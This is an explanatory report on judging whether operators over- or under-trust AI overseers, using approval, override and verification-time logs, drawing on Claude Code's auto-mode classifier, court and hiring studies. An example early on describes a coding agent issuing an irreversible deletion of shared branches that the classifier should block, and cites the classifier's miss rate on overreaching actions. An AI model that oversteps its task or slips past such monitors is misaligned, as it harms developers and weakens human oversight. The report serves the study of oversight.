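# Using operator behaviour to detect over-trust and under-trust in AI overseers

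## What trust in an AI overseer is, and what an operator's behaviour can show of it

An AI overseer is an AI system that checks, approves or blocks the outputs or actions of another AI system. The operator is the person who can accept or reject the overseer's verdicts and remains responsible for the result. An operator who trusts the overseer too much lets its mistakes through, while one who trusts it too little rejects correct verdicts and repeats work the overseer has already done well. Trust is a state of mind, so it can't be measured directly, but software can log how often operators override verdicts, how long they spend checking, and which cases they dispute. Researchers have studied such behaviour for decades, first with autopilots and factory controllers and more recently with AI advisers, but far fewer of their experiments involve an AI that checks another AI.

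For example, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands for a developer. In its "auto mode", a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks the riskier commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a developer asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. The classifier should block this command because the deletion is irreversible and the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the decision goes back to the developer. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 overreaching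 actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. If a bad deletion gets through, the developer has to explain the missing branches to colleagues.

### Three arrangements of approval

Under direct approval, the operator reviews an AI's work with no second AI in between. With Claude Code's older permission prompts, for example, the agent proposes a command and the developer allows or refuses it.

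In advised approval, an AI overseer gives a verdict and the operator sees it before deciding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital version, in which software flags possible misdiagnoses in AI-assisted brain scans and a senior radiologist audits the decisions.

Under delegated approval, as in auto mode, the operator lets the overseer decide and sees only the cases it escalates. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The developer therefore makes far fewer decisions that could be logged.

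One team can use more than one review arrangement. The programmer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that the Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly leaves the "outer layers" of the product to automated review.

The approval arrangement limits what an operator's record can show. Under direct approval, a refusal is evidence only about the operator's trust in the agent. Under advised approval, an operator who accepts a "safe" verdict may trust the overseer, or may trust the agent and barely glance at the verdict. Under delegated approval, the largest act of reliance is the choice to delegate, which happens once. The case-by-case record then covers only escalations, so when the overseer passes a harmful action without flagging it (a silent miss), there is no operator decision to record.

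### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definitions predate modern AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case whether the operator accepts, checks or rejects the AI overseer's verdict.

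In Lee and See's account, people's beliefs about a system shape their trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust shapes their intention to use the system, and the intention leads to reliance, which is an action, if circumstances allow. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, because other factors affect the later steps. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also have to rely on a system that they do not much trust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out.

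Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. Both are forms of miscalibrated trust. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding failures of behaviour misuse, which is over-reliance, and disuse, which is neglect of a system that would have helped. Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a malfunctioning navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

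A person's trust can be about right on average but too high in some cases and too low in others. Lee and See therefore add two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. Both matter for an overseer that is good at some checks and poor at others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A developer who follows that advice and leaves everything else to the classifier will have logs of heavy delegation on some days and line-by-line checking on others, even though the trust behind both may be steady and well calibrated.

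### Why one behaviour has several possible causes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. But most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Even a developer who has little trust in the agent may approve a command because a deadline is close, dozens of prompts have worn them down, their manager counts finished features but not refused commands, or they cannot tell what the command does.

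Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which makes blanket faith in the agent a less likely explanation for the 97%. It does not rule that explanation out, because plans appear less often than command prompts, are easier to read, and users may disagree with them over taste as much as safety.

Research on AI advisers faces the same difficulty. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists influences on reliance besides trust, including saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risk and exploring what a system can do. It adds that people with low confidence in a model may still accept its output without checking it when they lack the time or attention a task demands.

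Whether operators rely on a system also depends on their self-confidence. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) describes how researchers predict whether an operator will hand over a task by asking how much the operator trusts the system and how much they trust themselves. On this account, people rely on the system when they trust it more than themselves. An operator's trust can therefore fall a long way without any change in behaviour, as long as it stays above their self-confidence. A newcomer and an expert with the same opinion of an overseer may also behave differently because the expert is more confident in their own work.

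Operators' behaviour can be the opposite of what their attitudes would suggest. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman on conventional automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards machines caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See speculate that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system, but say this needs testing. The questionnaire measured a general disposition rather than trust in that particular machine, so the result does not show that trust is irrelevant to monitoring. It does give good reason not to infer operators' trust from how well they monitor, or the reverse.

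### Four outcomes of a decision

Any decision to accept or reject an AI output falls into one of four cells, provided that someone knows the right answer independently of both the operator and the AI (the ground truth).

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| AI output is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |

Two rates follow from the table:

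- Catch rate = caught errors ÷ (caught errors + missed errors)
- False-rejection rate = false rejections ÷ (false rejections + correct acceptances)

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. The catch rate is what that field calls the hit rate, and the false-rejection rate is the false-alarm rate. The two rates should be read together, because an operator who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

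The table can show differences between operators that their approval rates do not. Suppose two operators each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each rejects 30, so both have an approval rate of 97%. The first operator rejects 25 wrong outputs and 5 right ones, which gives a catch rate of 50% and a false-rejection rate of about 0.5%. The second rejects 2 wrong outputs and 28 right ones, which gives a catch rate of 4% and a false-rejection rate of about 3%.

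An overseer's verdict can be wrong in two ways, by passing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. An operator who accepts a wrong pass lets the harm happen, while one who accepts a wrong block loses some time. The same operator may be alert to one mistake and careless about the other, so it makes sense to fill in one table for passes and another for blocks.

### Over-reliance and inability

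Studies differ on whether a person who misses an error in an AI's advice has over-relied on it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice. Ten of them counted accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. By this definition, a person who would have got the answer wrong alone, receives wrong advice and ends with a wrong answer has over-relied. Ten other studies used a stricter scheme from Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves this case out because the advice changed nothing.

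Operators should be judged by the stricter reading, in which over-reliance means accepting AI output when the operator would have done better without it, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that would have given a better result. Someone who misses an error they could never have found is not over-relying. For example, a developer may not know that a forced push can overwrite colleagues' work on the shared server. If the overseer wrongly passes such a command and the developer accepts it, this is not over-reliance, because the developer would have approved the command without the overseer too. Telling this person to trust the overseer less would achieve little, except perhaps to make them refuse more commands at random. They need training, a clearer display or a more knowledgeable colleague.

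In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish the loss caused by following an AI too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with the help of an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this excess reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall arose because participants could not tell which of the AI's answers to accept, so a campaign to lower their trust would have addressed the smaller problem.

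Comparing an operator's reliance with what they would have done alone is also difficult, because what they would have done depends on their time and habits. A developer might miss a dangerous command at a glance but find it in five minutes of reading. Accepting the command at a glance is over-reliance if the job allows five minutes, but if it allows only three seconds, whoever set the pace is at fault. Anthropic makes a similar comparison when it discusses its classifier's 17% miss rate. The classifier is a large improvement for a developer who would otherwise have switched off every check, but arguably a step back for one who reviews each action carefully. Delegating to it is therefore sensible for the first developer and possibly over-reliance for the second, even though the overseer and the log entry are the same.

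This is why 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a two-step protocol, in which people record their own judgement, see the AI's, and may then revise their own. In ordinary work people rarely record that first judgement, and delegated approval is designed to do without it.

An operator's inability to catch the overseer's mistakes can also hide overtrust. The developer who knows nothing about forced pushes may wrongly believe that the overseer never errs, yet do no worse as a result, because they couldn't have caught its mistakes anyway. The belief does harm only once the developer has learned enough to catch mistakes but doesn't check for them.

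### From logged behaviour to a judgement about trust

Kohn and colleagues list nine behavioural measures that researchers have used as signs of trust in automation. Six of them translate readily to an operator and an AI overseer:

- agreement, or how often the operator goes along with a verdict
- decision time
- response time after an alert
- verification, such as opening the file that a command would change
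- intervention, such as halting the agent mid-task
- delegation, the choice to hand approval over

Operators' settings, as well as their sessions, show evidence of delegation. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Following an established model of trust in organisations, Kohn and colleagues classify agreement, decision time, verification, intervention and delegation as measures of risk-taking. In this model, risk-taking comes after trust, but people can also take risks without trust, as gamblers do. Inferring trust from any of these measures therefore requires further information.

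*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a study design that measures trust, reliance, the robot's capability and the player's own skill separately, so experimenters can check each against the others. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can pass any share of the work to a robot. A solo round first establishes the speed at which each player sorts 80% of the pieces. In later rounds the robot can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes, and the game pauses every 20 pieces for players to report how far they trust the robot and themselves.

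An organisation that runs an AI overseer usually starts with only the figures on how much operators rely on it. An investigator then has to work out which logged behaviours can be used to infer that trust is miscalibrated. Before making that inference, they must find out what the right answers were, what the operator could have done unaided, and what pressures the operator was under when deciding.

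## Counting approvals and overrides

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that an operator rejects or changes, and the approval rate is the remainder. Both are easy to calculate, because approval software usually logs every acceptance and refusal, and nobody has to establish the right answers first. Because it is calculated without those answers, the override rate counts caught errors and false rejections together.

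### What goes into the rate

Suppose that a share *e* of an AI's outputs is wrong, and that the operator has a catch rate of *h* and a false-rejection rate of *f*. Caught errors then make up *e·h* of all outputs, and false rejections make up (1 − *e*)·*f*. Adding them gives the override rate *O*:

*O* = *e·h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Two operators oversee an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. Operator A rejects 80% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the correct ones, so A's override rate is 4% + 0.95% = 4.95%. Operator B rejects 5% of each, so B's override rate is 0.25% + 4.75% = 5%.

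| Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 400 | 25 |
| Right outputs rejected | 95 | 475 |
| All rejections | 495 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 100 | 475 |

Operator B is as likely to reject a correct output as a wrong one, so B does no better than rejecting one output in twenty at random. B lets through almost five times as many errors as A, but a manager who sees only override rates would think the two perform equally well.

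A longer log of the same kind would not separate them, because the formula has two unknowns even when the error rate is known. With *e* and *O* both at 5%, it reduces to *h* = 1 − 19*f*. Every catch rate from 0% to 100% fits this equation, each with a matching false-rejection rate between 0% and about 5.3%. Right outputs are 19 times as common as wrong ones here, so a small change in the false-rejection rate offsets a large change in the catch rate. The override rate depends less on whether the operator catches the AI's errors as those errors become rarer.

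### What the rate proves once the error rate is known

Every error the operator catches is an override, so the catch rate is at most the override rate *O* divided by the AI's error rate *e*. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the operator overrides 3% of its outputs, the catch rate is at most 60%, and at least two outputs in every hundred are errors that the operator accepted. When the override rate is below the error rate, the operator must have accepted some errors. This doesn't prove over-reliance, since the operator may have been unable to find those errors with or without the AI.

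If the override rate *O* exceeds the error rate *e*, at least the excess must be overrides of correct outputs, so the false-rejection rate is at least (*O* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). For example, if an AI errs on 5% of outputs and an operator overrides 12%, the operator must be rejecting at least 7.4% of the correct ones.

Both bounds work in one direction only. With a 3% override rate, the catch rate can be at most 60%, but the operator may also have caught nothing. The bounds rule out almost nothing when the override rate equals the error rate, as it does for Operator B and very nearly does for Operator A.

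Someone also has to estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of outputs, including accepted ones. Small samples are not much use. If a reviewer finds 10 errors in 200 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 2.7% to 9%. An operator who overrides 3% of outputs could have caught every error if the true rate is 2.7%, but at most a third of them if it is 9%. With 100 errors in a sample of 2,000, the interval narrows to about 4.1% to 6%, so the operator caught at most 73% of errors, even assuming the lowest rate in that range.

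An AI overseer's blocks can be wrong far more often than its passes. Suppose an overseer performs as Anthropic's auto-mode classifier did in tests, missing 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocking 0.4% of harmless ones, and that one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, it blocks 83 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly 83% of its blocks are wrong. Only 17 of its roughly 99,500 passes are wrong. An operator who saw every block and overrode half of them might look distrustful, but would still leave at least about 40% of the wrong blocks in place. Accepting every pass would be a mistake only about once in 6,000 cases, though that mistake could be serious.

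### How the rate limits accuracy

The override rate also limits how accurate the final decisions can be. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) worked out these limits in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* for yes-or-no decisions made with an AI adviser that is right more than half the time. They use the term "rate of adherence" for the approval rate. In the notation above, if *O* is at most 1 − *e*, final accuracy lies between 1 − *e* − *O* and 1 − |*O* − *e*|. Accuracy is highest when the operator overrides all the wrong advice before any right advice, and lowest when the operator overrides only right advice.

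In their example, an adviser is right in 7 cases out of 10 and the person follows it in 7. If those are the 7 cases where the adviser is right, every decision is correct. If the person instead overrides 3 right recommendations and accepts all 3 wrong ones, only 4 decisions are correct. A person who can't tell good advice from bad will be right 58% of the time on average, which is worse than the 70% they would get by always following the adviser. For Operators A and B, accuracy could be between about 90% and 100%. A reaches 98%, which is better than the AI's 95%, while B reaches 90.5%, which is worse.

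Schoeffer and colleagues also show that once the override rate is more than twice the AI's error rate, final accuracy is always lower than the AI's own, however skilled the person. This result depends on counting all mistakes equally, which makes it a poor guide to safety. If 1% of an agent's commands are harmful and a developer refuses 3%, including every harmful one, the developer's accuracy is 98%. Approving everything would score 99% and let every harmful command through. The paper sketches an extension that replaces accuracy with a score that can weight the two kinds of mistake differently.

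Accuracy can rise without people getting better at spotting errors. Among people who cannot tell right advice from wrong, expected accuracy goes up whenever they follow the adviser more often. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and two kinds of explanation for its advice, each of which raises people's final accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first cuts adherence from 50% to 30%, and people override every wrong recommendation but also many correct ones. The second raises adherence to 90%, and people override only correct recommendations.

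For a yes-or-no task, the override rate, the AI's accuracy and the final accuracy together determine all four cells of the outcome table. Schoeffer and colleagues did this calculation for an earlier experiment on AI advice with explanations. The advice was right 67.4% of the time, participants followed 85.9% of it, and their final accuracy was 61.5%. Judging by the override rate alone, the catch rate could have been as high as 43%. The full calculation gives a catch rate of about 13% and a false-rejection rate of about 15%, so participants did slightly worse than they would have by overriding at random.

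### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. The refusal rate had therefore fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

Users may have become more likely to approve by reflex, but a better agent would produce the same drop in rejections. If users always rejected 80% of the commands they should refuse and 1% of the rest, a fall in the share of bad commands from 7.6% to 2.5% would explain the whole drop. If that share had stayed at 7.6%, the proportion of bad commands that users caught would have had to fall from 80% to about 27%. Anthropic released stronger models between the two reports, so the commands likely improved, but the amount can't be determined from the approval figures. A test measured the catch rate directly by presenting each of 1,053 paid testers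 with a planted dangerous command.

Users reject 39% of plans. By the same arithmetic, people with those fixed habits would reject that share if about 48% of plans deserved rejection. That 48% may sound high, but taste may account for some of it.

The approval rate also leaves out every decision users made in advance. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules are broad. Anthropic counts 5% of users who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules for interpreters such as Python have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. None of the commands that run in these ways are counted as approvals, so the share of all commands that go ahead without objection must be higher than 97%.

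Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows a different form of override, the interruption, in which a user stops the agent while it is working. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions rise as well, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

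Experienced users use auto-approval more than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. A manager would conclude from auto-approval alone that they trust the agent more and supervise it less, and from interruptions alone the opposite. Anthropic interprets the two together as a change in how users supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and it means that a fair count of overrides has to include both refusals and interruptions.

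Several other explanations fit. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it. Both figures are averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so they don't show that the same people auto-approve and interrupt. If the interruptions came mostly from users who still approve by hand, the auto-approvers might hardly be watching.

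Many interruptions aren't rejections of the agent's work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from users who had already got enough help to carry on alone. Users may also interrupt less when the agent stops to ask questions, which Claude Code does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

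Counts of approvals and overrides are easier to interpret alongside outcomes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If staff had simply stopped paying attention, the success rate should not have risen this much unless the agent was improving fast enough to compensate. Claude judged whether tasks succeeded, so this evidence is weaker than it would be with an independent check.

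Counts of an AI overseer's own decisions are just as ambiguous. At the software company Gusto, the auto-mode classifier blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 25 checked actions has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one wrong block, if mistakes occur independently. Wrong blocks alone could therefore account for nearly all of Gusto's figure. To find out whether they do, someone would have to review the blocked commands.

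### Judging overrides by what happened next

Economists have studied overrides in workplaces and courts where later events show whether a decision was good. The people they studied used statistical tools that give advice, so the findings are about advisers rather than AI overseers.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants. The average exception rate was 22%. The researchers judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed, since turnover is costly for these firms and the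 median worker left after 99 days.

Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with job tenures 6% to 7% shorter, even among managers at the same location. For workers whose output the firms recorded, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the exceptions had raised productivity to make up for the shorter tenures. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something that the test did not capture, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

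The study has a weakness common to many override logs. The researchers could see who was hired but not who had received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such false exceptions are less likely, and the result held. A log of AI approvals can be misleading in a similar way, for example when a developer rejects a correct command because the server is down.

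Overrides can be harmful on average but useful in some cases. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The merchants did better than the tool on growth-stage products, but their overrides lost money on mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that the tool has less sales history for newer products.

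Bail hearings provide the clearest real-life counterpart to Operators A and B. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

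A judge may override the algorithm out of general leniency or because they disagree about a particular defendant, and only the second tests their judgement. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest would have missed court or been arrested again. By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

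The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a supervisor could not have identified the better judges from their override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

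Override rates in court also change for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with the advice changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. Operators who expect to be blamed for overruling an AI overseer may likewise follow it more often without trusting it more.

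### The outcomes that nobody sees

Overrides are hard to judge by their results because an outcome appears only for the option someone chose. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. When a judge detains a defendant, for example, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. A comparison based only on released defendants is biased, because judges decide whom to release partly by how risky each defendant seems.

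So many outcomes can be missing that the data are almost useless. Angelova and colleagues calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm under two extreme assumptions: that no detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, and that all of them would have. The share ranged from 0% to 98%.

They narrowed it by using the court's practice of assigning judges to cases almost at random, which gives each judge a similar mix of people. For defendants below a given risk score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be unseen, to estimate misconduct for the whole group, including the people judges had detained. The method requires many decision-makers, near-random assignment and an agreed goal. Even with 62 judges, the estimates for individual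 judges were generally too imprecise to distinguish good judges from bad ones reliably.

Records of operators approving an AI's commands have a similar gap, because refused commands never run. Suppose a developer handles 10,000 commands, refuses 300, and 40 of the approved ones later cause damage. If all 300 refusals were justified, the developer caught 300 of 340 bad commands, or 88%, but if none were, the catch rate is zero. The incident log is the same in both cases, and it may be incomplete because some damage takes months to surface. It is equally hard to distinguish an AI overseer's correct blocks from its false alarms using outcomes alone.

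Unlike a court, a software team can sometimes find out what a refused action would have done, by running the command in a disposable copy of the system. This works for commands that delete files, but not for ones that leak a password or email a customer. In hospitals that review overridden drug alerts, a pharmacist or doctor reads the patient's chart and judges whether the override was justified, even if the patient came to no harm. However, the reviewer may miss what the prescriber missed or be swayed by knowing how the case turned out.

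## Timing verification and logging how operators check

Approval counts and incident reports record a decision and its consequences, but not the checking that came before the decision. Software can log part of that checking as it happens, even if nobody knows the right answer yet.

### What software can record

The simplest measure is the time to decision, which runs from when a verdict appears until the operator accepts or rejects it. A log can also show which files the operator opened, how far they scrolled and what they edited, and a camera can estimate where they looked.

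Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey compared two of these measures in *Misuse of automation*. In their study, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. The aid was conventional automation, but it resembled an overseer because it monitored another automatic system. The researchers timed how long each participant took after the alarm to confirm or veto the diagnosis. They also measured what share of the readings needed for verification each participant had opened. The simulation hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds. An approval tool that shows everything on one screen does not provide this evidence of what people looked at.

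Participants who had seen the aid fail early in the session opened 97.4% of the needed readings on later faults, against 92.0% for those who had not. The two groups' verification times did not differ significantly, so timing alone would not have revealed the extra checking.

Gaze records come closer to showing what a person read. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a research prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. The prototype stores this viewing history with the text on the screen.

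### Cleaning the raw times

Raw verification times depend heavily on the item being checked. Dividing the item's word count by a reading speed gives a rough expected time for prose, but not for code, where a short passage can be hard. It is better to compare an operator's time with the times other operators took on the same item.

Idle time is harder to deal with. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged a participant as idle after three seconds without any input. But someone reading carefully may go much longer than that without touching the mouse, so deleting every idle period would remove much of the reading time. It is safer to keep short pauses, stop timing when the operator switches to an unrelated window, and check whether the results hold with a different cut-off for long absences.

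Operators also get faster with practice. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking study of code review, used a statistical model that adjusts viewing times for the person, the piece of code and the order of the tasks. A simpler version for an approval log would be:

log(expected time) = baseline + operator + item + practice

Suppose an item takes most people 100 seconds, this operator usually needs 80% of the normal time, and practice has cut times by a further 10%. The expected time is 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 seconds, so a decision after 36 seconds took half as long as expected.

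These adjustments can also remove the evidence an investigator wants. If an operator has always approved at a glance, their baseline is already short, and none of their decisions will look unusually quick. A gradual fall in times may mean that the operator has learned the job or that they have stopped reading, and the practice term removes the fall in either case. Catch rates can fall during long sessions, so a late speed-up may reflect tiredness. Investigators can use the adjusted times to spot changes within one person's work, but they still need the unadjusted times to spot someone who never reads.

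### Separating rapid decisions from effortful ones

Any fixed cut-off between a glance and a proper look is arbitrary. A mixture model estimates the boundary from the log instead, by treating the recorded times as a blend of rapid and effortful decisions. If a share *π* of decisions is rapid, the distribution of times *t* is:

*f*(*t*) = *π·r*(*t*) + (1 − *π*)·*s*(*t*)

Here *r* is the distribution of rapid times and *s* the distribution of effortful ones. Analysts often use lognormal curves for both, which have a long tail of slow responses. Software fits the model to the whole log and then calculates the probability that a decision taking time *t* was rapid, which is *π·r*(*t*)/*f*(*t*).

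For example, suppose the fitted model puts 30% of decisions in the rapid group, with a median of 4 seconds, and the rest in the effortful group, with a median of 60 seconds. With typical spreads (standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.6 in the logarithm of time), a 6-second decision is almost certainly rapid. The probability that a decision is rapid falls to about 63% at 12 seconds and under 2% at 20 seconds.

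The model finds two clusters of times, and calling one of them "effortful" is an interpretation. The clusters may come from two kinds of item, such as familiar one-line commands and long scripts, so the times need cleaning first. The rapid group can include both an expert who recognises a harmless command in two seconds and someone who clicked without looking, while the effortful group can include an operator who took a phone call. In multiple-choice tests, researchers can check whether rapid answers are right only as often as guesses would be. For operators, they can compare catch rates in the two groups, using cases with known errors.

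### What a six-second approval proves

An operator who reads 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds to read a 400-word item. If they approve it after 6 seconds, they have had time for only about 24 words, so they can't have read the whole item. An approval after 100 seconds doesn't show that they read it all, let alone understood it, because they may have read the first half twice or answered a message.

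The minimum reading time applies only to approvals, because an operator who sees an obvious fault on the first line can reasonably reject the item after six seconds.

A very quick approval is not always careless, since the operator may have read the item earlier in another window or may plan to read it later. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from coding agents. Some practitioners set limits in advance, some watch the agent as it works, and some review the result afterwards. Approving an edit in two seconds and then reading the finished changes closely is reasonable if the edit is easy to undo, but it is dangerous to handle a command that deletes a database this way.

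Claim reviews at the American health insurer Cigna are an example of decisions made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the case. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to their report, which drew on company documents and former staff, software flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match the procedure, and doctors signed off the denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

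Cigna first called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply that July, Cigna (2023) said that the software simply matches codes, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that the review takes place after treatment, that 94% of the claims reviewed are paid automatically, and that doctors can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a corrected code. Cigna also said that its medical directors review the mismatches, but it did not dispute the 1.2-second average or give another figure.

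If the average is right, the doctors could have done almost no checking of their own. That doesn't show that they trusted the software too much. The former executive who led the system's development told ProPublica that it was designed to spare doctors from reviewing each claim, and monthly scorecards tracked how many cases each doctor had cleared. The average also doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. At least one was wrong, because an outside reviewer found that a patient's $350 vitamin D test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. But Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so most such mistakes would probably never have been discovered.

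### How much checking is enough

An operator who skips a check may be making a sensible choice. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that complacency can be judged only against an optimal rate of checking. A missed error does not prove complacency, because a person who checks at that rate will still miss some.

Suppose a check costs $15 of the operator's time, an undetected error costs $2,000, and checking always finds the error. If 1% of items are wrong, skipping a check costs $20 on average, so checking pays. At an error rate of 0.5%, skipping costs only $10 on average, so checking wastes money. The break-even error rate is 15/2,000, or 0.75%.

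Few checks find every error. If this operator's checks find 60% of them, the break-even rate rises to 1.25%, and checking is no longer worthwhile when 1% of items are wrong. A less skilled operator may therefore be right to check less often, though they would look complacent in the log.

An average error rate can also mislead. Suppose about 0.5% of all items are wrong, but the rate is 4% among the riskiest tenth and about 0.1% among the rest. If checks catch every error, a $15 check saves $80 on average on a risky item but only about $2 on a safe one. The best operator would therefore check only the risky tenth, and their log would show nine quick approvals for every slow check.

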